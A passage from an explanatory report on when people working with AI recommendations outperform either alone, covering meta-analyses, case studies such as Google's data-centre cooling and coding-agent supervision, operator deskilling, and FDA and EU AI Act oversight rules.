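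The last two rows match the clinical studies. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given about 88% for the reviews and 95% for the birds. The pair could therefore have beaten both the person and the AI alone on either task, but did so only with the birds.

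Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the gain formula also suggests a simpler explanation. An unjustified takeover lowers performance more when the system is much better than the operator, so the pair could lose in one task and gain in another even if people were equally good at choosing when to take over in both.

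Explanations and stated confidence made no significant difference to complementarity in the review, but the kind of task did. Complementarity averaged −0.27 for decisions between fixed options, which make up most of what operators do. It averaged +0.19 for creating content such as text or images, although that figure taken by itself was not clearly different from zero.

### Feedback, newer systems and other ways to combine judgements

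The average may reflect the experiments as much as the people. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and recorded what participants had a chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the 74 papers included feedback on the right answers.

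Experiments that gave both explanations and feedback had an average complementarity of +0.30, while those that gave explanations without feedback averaged −0.31. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One would expect this pattern if explanations only suggest where a system may fail and operators need outcomes to confirm it.

The evidence is thin, however. The positive average comes from 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment in the review gave feedback to a randomly chosen half of its participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that only experiments that vary the opportunity to learn can settle the question.

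Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, this one limited to generative AI. AI agents find the studies and extract the results. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of these results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Excluding the most unusual experiments reduces this shortfall to 0.20.

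When the AI explained its recommendations, experiments showed a larger improvement over people alone. When the person and AI handled different parts of the task, results were better on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas for further experiments because the studies differ in many ways at once. The automated method may also have introduced errors, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

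In some cases, a person and a system together do beat either alone, including in work close to an operator's. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on ordering stock that compared three arrangements: people who saw a conventional algorithm's recommendation, a language model that received the same recommendation, and people who saw the language model's proposal based on it. The third arrangement averaged 0.534, about 10% more than the better of the other two, which averaged 0.484. The "human-only" group already had the conventional algorithm's advice, so this was a harder test than a comparison with manual control.

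Software can also combine independent judgements without anyone having to choose between them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written patient cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors, which partly cancelled out. Nobody in such a group has to recognise when the AI is wrong. But an operator in advisory mode sees the recommendation before he decides, and he gets this benefit only if he weighs the recommendation well.

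### Advice that someone else has to follow

An operator who doesn't make decisions more accurate can still be useful if other people have to act on those decisions. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this with a large German savings bank in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*. They trained a model on about a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. Then 27 of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the model's risk rating, and made the final decision on whether to recommend investing.

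The advisers' final recommendations matched the model's 70% of the time, so the advisers did not simply copy the model. They also did not improve on its accuracy. Theirs was three percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

In the second stage, customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, then received advice and decided again. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. The banker group followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often, after adjustment for differences in the customers and the advice they received. On the four loans where both groups received identical advice, the banker group followed it 79% of the time and the AI group 68%.

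A third group got the banker's advice with no mention of the AI, and followed it about as often as the group that knew about both, so customers don't seem to have valued the combination itself. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust in a human adviser, partly because the effect was stronger for riskier loans. In a later online experiment, everyone got identical advice with a stated accuracy of 70%, and people again followed the banker and AI together more often than the AI alone.

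The researchers estimated that customers with a banker's advice earned about 45% more from their final decisions. They gained because the advice was fairly good: seven of the ten recommendations were right in both groups. If the advice had been bad, the banker's involvement would have made customers more likely to follow it and earn less. The field experiment included only 130 customers, and each recommendation was the most common one among several advisers, so a single adviser's recommendations might have produced different results.

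### Time, workload and responsibility

A small gain in accuracy may not be worth the work it requires. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that the usual definition of complementarity ignores both the size of the gain and the time, effort, training and monitoring needed to achieve it. They propose that researchers aim for *efficient complementarity*, which takes these demands into account.

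Suppose the cooling plant's operator needs ten minutes to decide a case himself and one minute to judge whether a recommendation needs his attention.

| | Manual control | Full autonomy | Advisory mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions out of 1,000 | 805 | 895 | 917.5 |
| Operator's time on decisions | 167 hours | 0 hours | 45 hours |

Compared with manual control, advisory mode saves 122 hours and prevents over 100 mistakes. Compared with full autonomy, it takes two hours of the operator's time for each mistake it prevents. That time is well spent if a mistake would ruin laboratory samples, but not if it would only waste a few euros of electricity. The same trade-off applied in the Siemens factory, where workers with heatmaps did only slightly better than the software but still had to look at every circuit board. Full autonomy also requires human work, since someone has to maintain the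 software and notice when it fails.

The average time also doesn't show when the work arrives. An operator can easily spare a minute per recommendation on a quiet afternoon but not when three alarms sound at once, and unusual conditions often set off several alarms. An operator who then accepts every recommendation contributes nothing in the situations where they could help most. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* gives a weak hint of such an effect. In this randomised simulation, the benefit of AI assistance seemed to shrink as physicians' workload rose, but the result could be chance (p = 0.08). The assisted physicians did not differ significantly from the AI alone.

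Responsibility can justify an operator's role even without a gain in accuracy. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* describes AI as good at enforcing rules and keeping logs but unable to bear responsibility. It is clear who answers for a decision under manual control, but under full autonomy the question of responsibility shifts to the people who built the system and those who deployed it. Yang and colleagues cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems.

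In advisory mode, the operator is responsible for the result, but his influence on it depends on how he reviews the recommendations. If he approves all 1,000 recommendations in the cooling plant, the plant performs as it would under full autonomy, and he answers for 105 mistakes that he did nothing to prevent. A company that wants him to take real responsibility has to give him the time and information he needs to disagree with the system.

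The company also has to find out whether the operator's disagreements help. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, on cases where the right answer is known, and that a good overall average can hide a group for which the pair does worse. In the cooling plant, the pair is right in 76% of unusual cases, compared with 40% for the system alone, but it does slightly worse in ordinary cases, at 93.5% compared with 95%.

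By the theorem on overrides, the company can compare the pair with full autonomy without reviewing every decision. If the operator always follows an answer that he and the software agree on, the company only has to examine the about 66 cases a season in which he overruled the software and count how often he was right. Some of these will stay undecided because nobody can tell whether one chiller would have kept the water cold. The company could settle some of them by running the rejected recommendation through a simulation of the plant, or by following it on days when a mistake would do little harm.

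## How the division of work changes as trust grows

Operators who have seen a system succeed often want to stop checking every recommendation. But giving up those checks changes what they see, what they practise and which mistakes they can still correct.

### From advice to direct control in Google's data centres

Google's data centres went through this change with equipment much like that in the invented cooling plant. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a system that recommended ways to cool the buildings with less energy. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort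 and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without making the changes by hand.

By August 2018, the AI controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it went through the same steps:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
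3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence and those that break safety limits set by the operators. It then picks the actions that should use the least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checks these actions against a second set of limits and carries them out.

Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rule-based automation at any time. Google also limited the AI to a narrow range of settings, giving up some possible savings for safety.

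One decision every five minutes adds up to 288 a day. At a minute each, approving them all would have taken an operator almost five hours a day, even if software had carried out the approved actions.

When the AI first took direct control, cooling was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline, and nine months later it was about 30% more efficient. The AI also kept finding practices that surprised the operators, such as using winter weather to produce colder water than normal.

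These figures don't show that direct control saves more than advice. Gamble and Gao give no savings figure for the years when operators carried out the recommendations, and they don't say whether the baseline includes those years. The AI's training data also grew about sevenfold while the savings rose, so an advisory system might have improved too. The case also doesn't isolate any effect of explanations, which Gamble and Gao don't mention. Operators could have learned to spread the load just by seeing the same recommendation repeatedly. The case is better evidence about operators' motives, because those who valued the advice still wanted to stop carrying it out themselves.

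### Four ways to divide the work

The cooling plant's operator could keep a role in any of the following ways.

| Form | What the operator does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Accepts or rejects it before anything happens | Approves every chiller start | Takes time, and approval can become a habit |
| Handling exceptions | Decides only the cases the system passes on | Decides when two thermometers disagree | Mistakes that the system doesn't flag go through |
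| Setting limits | Fixes in advance what the system may do | Keeps the water between 6 and 8 °C | Covers only dangers that someone foresaw |
| Auditing afterwards | Reviews a sample of past decisions | Reviews 50 decisions a season | Finds mistakes after the damage |

Google's operators moved from approving the system's actions to setting limits on them, and kept the right to take back control. Only the first arrangement, in which operators approved actions, is strictly advisory.

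Setting limits works well for the closed pump if someone anticipates the problem. A rule that no chiller may start without water flowing through it would block the dangerous action every time, even if the operator wasn't paying attention. Auditing can uncover problems that nobody foresaw, but a small random sample easily misses a rare one. If a fault affects ten of the season's 1,000 decisions, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. The auditor would do better to pick decisions from days with unusual work in the maintenance log.

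### Learning which cases to pass on

For a person to handle the exceptions, the system has to pass on the right cases. In *learning to defer*, engineers train the system to do this using past cases with the system's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. The system then uses a new case's inputs to estimate whether it or the person is more likely to be right.

Suppose an inspection line handles three kinds of casting, and the crack detector's confidence matches its accuracy.

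| Casting | Share of castings | Detector right | Inspector right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, familiar design | 80% | 98% | 94% |
| Oily surface | 10% | 70% | 60% |
| New design | 10% | 75% | 95% |

The detector alone is right 92.9% of the time and the inspector alone 90.7%. A simple rule that sent the inspector every casting for which the detector's confidence is below 80% would give him the oily castings as well as the new designs, and overall accuracy would rise to 93.9%. But he is even worse than the detector at judging oily castings. A system that has learned to compare the detector with the inspector sends him only the new designs, which raises accuracy to 94.9% and halves his work.

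Comparing costs as well as accuracy takes one more step. The system should pass on a case when

(inspector's accuracy − detector's accuracy) × cost of a mistake > cost of the inspector's time

If a mistake costs €30, passing a new design to the inspector saves €6 on average, so it is worthwhile if the inspector's time costs €1. In *Consistent estimators for learning to defer to an expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) build the choice of whether to defer into the model by adding "ask the expert" to its possible outputs. The model can then specialise in the cases it handles itself.

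The cooling software could not learn to hand the operator the cases with a closed pump, because it has no record of the pumps. If nothing else in its data distinguishes those cases, it can compare only the overall averages, 89.5% for itself and 80.5% for the operator, so it would keep every case. Learning to defer therefore works best where the data show which cases are difficult, and worst where the operator's advantage comes from contextual knowledge that the data lack.

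The comparison can also become outdated. Once the detector handles the familiar castings alone, the inspector no longer judges them, so the system keeps using his old record even if his skill changes.

### Narrowing the choice of actions

Another way to share the work is for the system to rule out bad actions and the person to choose among the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which the player fights a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others.

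An AI scores each burning tile from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best. The player may choose any tile whose score is within ε of the best score, apart from a small random adjustment. If the scores are 1.00, 0.95, 0.92, 0.60 and 0, the player can choose any of the first three tiles when ε = 0.1. At ε = 0, only the top tile is available, so the player has no choice. At ε = 1, the player can choose any burning tile.

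The experiment had 1,600 participants, who each played ten games in which their score fell with every tile that caught fire. The AI alone scored much better than people alone. With the best setting, around ε = 0.1, people using the system scored 29.65% better than people without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone. Participants didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, because the game did not let them choose actions the AI rated poorly.

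The gain over the AI is small, and the researchers chose the best setting from the same games they used to measure it, which tends to exaggerate an advantage. In theory, the best setting can't be worse on average than either the AI or the person alone, because ε = 0 and ε = 1 reproduce those two arrangements, but engineers need enough trials to find it.

The method prevents an operator from making some correct overrides as well as wrong ones. This would help in settings like the clinical studies where wrong overrides of a strong AI outnumbered correct ones. But if the cooling software had ruled out the only safe action on the day the pump was closed, the operator would have needed a way to go outside the restricted list. He would then have had to judge when to go outside the list, and the method was meant to remove that decision.

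### What users of AI agents do

Some of the largest records of people handing over work come from *agents*, AI systems that use tools to act, such as by editing files or running programs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead turn on automatic approval for all actions, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

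| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn here is the work the agent does from when the user sends a message until the agent next stops. The figures for automatic approval compare people with fewer than 50 sessions to people with about 750.

People seem to supervise the agent both less and more because, according to Anthropic, they change how they supervise it. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run steps in when it goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the rise in interruptions slight, but the increase of four percentage points nearly doubles the rate.

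Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and some may have discovered that they can change the default setting. People who disliked the agent's work probably stopped before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. None of the figures measures how many of the agent's mistakes either group caught.

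In Anthropic's sample, 32% of users' interruptions gave the agent missing technical context or corrections, which is how contextual knowledge would enter this kind of work. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This resembles learning to defer, but Anthropic notes that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

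Users hand over some kinds of decisions more than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent did more work per instruction for users with more expertise in the task, typically taking about 12 actions after an expert's message and about five after a novice's.

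When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached a success that could be confirmed from the record, such as passing tests, in 15% of cases, compared with 4% for novices. An AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so part of the link between them may come from how it rated them. Software is also unusually easy to test, so the pattern may not hold in a plant or clinic.

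### Deciding when an AI may act alone

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) compared handing control to an AI with taking its advice. They organised 24 matches of a trivia game that involved both, in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents. On some questions, an AI could answer for its team without permission, and a wrong answer could cost points and shut the team out of the question. The team could *mute* the AI, which stopped it from answering alone for the rest of the game. On other questions, the team gave its own answer first, then saw suggestions from two AIs and made the final decision.

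Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting. In one match, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after a description of a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The right answer was Christ, and the AI's team muted it immediately.

Muting helped eight of the nine teams. On average, these teams captured 79% of the points they could have gained by muting with perfect knowledge of the questions to come. But only 9% of mutings came at the best moment. 73% came too late, often after wrong answers had lost them points, and 18% came too early, by 9.8 questions on average in a game of 20. Gor and colleagues also report that the average muting was 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit their other figures. Those allow an average of at most 1.8.

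A muted AI still gave suggestions on the questions where the team made the final decision. Teams could therefore refuse to let an AI act alone but keep it as an adviser, a distinction that a single trust rating would not reveal. With the AIs as advisers, teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% on their first answers to 81.7% on their final ones. This was higher than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the right AI suggestion whenever there was one. The gain may be unusually large because the organisers had chosen questions on which people and AI have different strengths.

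The teams could watch an AI fail and mute it within minutes, but plant operators may go months without seeing a failure and may be out of practice when they do see one.

### Skill loss and late detection of failures

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, but leave operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Operators must then watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

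Watching automation is hard because people can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. It is also hard to take over, since manual skill fades without practice and the operator needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge pointed out that operators in some plants came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

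Automation can also hide a failure while it develops. Suppose the first chiller in the cooling plant slowly loses capacity. The controller compensates by running the second chiller harder, so the water stays at 7 °C and the temperature display doesn't change. When the second chiller reaches its limit, the water warms quickly. An operator who had been adjusting the chillers by hand would probably have noticed weeks earlier that the second one was doing more of the work.

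Skill loss can also remove the benefit of having an operator. In the earlier calculation, the cooling plant's operator made it 2.25 percentage points more accurate than full autonomy. If his own accuracy drops from 85% to 60% in unusual conditions and from 80% to 70% in ordinary ones, the same pattern of takeovers with the same software makes the plant 0.65 points less accurate than full autonomy.

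Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in the meta-analysis *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had worked with more automation tended to perform worse and know less about the situation. Researchers call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

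Automation was most likely to weaken operators' ability to cope with failures once it moved from analysing information to choosing actions. A recommendation system already chooses actions, since it proposes what to do even if the operator carries it out. Using a system only for advice may therefore weaken this ability before anyone gives the system direct control.

Researchers disagree about whether the lumberjack effect holds outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found no such trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the effect. Professional training may protect operators, but it is unclear how much.

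Some skills also last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. These thinking skills are closer to the ones an operator needs to judge a recommendation.

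A more recent study suggests that advice alone can have this effect. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in all. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. Still, three months is a short time for such a large drop, and the doctors had made the decisions themselves throughout.

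Bainbridge suggested that operators keep in practice by controlling the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or by training on a simulator if that is impossible. This practice is hardest to justify where automation works best, because operators there almost never need to step in. A company that adopts full autonomy can skip the practice only if it has another way to cope when the system fails, such as the rule-based control that Google kept as a backup.

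### Rules on reviewable advice and human oversight

In the United States, showing the basis of a recommendation can help to exempt clinical software from regulation as a medical device. A 2016 law created the exemption, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration on how it interprets the law. The version of 29 January 2026, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists four conditions. The software must:

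- not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace
- work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines
- support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement
- enable the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also identify missing or corrupted data for the individual patient. This resembles the list of inputs that helped people adjust demand forecasts. The FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant information first, to avoid overloading the reader.

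The FDA says software for urgent decisions does not meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. For example, a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble may be exempt from device requirements, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours would remain under FDA oversight. The National Law Review notes that many health care settings might count as time-critical, so developers of software for those settings still face a higher risk of regulation. Software that analyses X-rays remains a device no matter how clearly it shows its reasons.

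The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the law's conditions in other ways. The exemption also depends on what the software is *intended* to enable. In some cases, a developer may need to test whether professionals can use the information, but it doesn't generally have to show that the information leads them to reject more wrong recommendations.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on the system.

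Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so in some cases it could be enough for a person to set limits or handle exceptions. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Anthropic argues against rules that require approval of every action, because they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the evidence that people accept wrong recommendations supports its doubt about routine approval.

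In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that responsibility is divided unevenly between the providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. A provider can warn about automation bias, but the plant or hospital using the system decides how many recommendations one person has to review in a shift.

These oversight requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety laws. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which is one of the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk. Software that only optimises performance, such as a program that saves electricity in a cooling plant, doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
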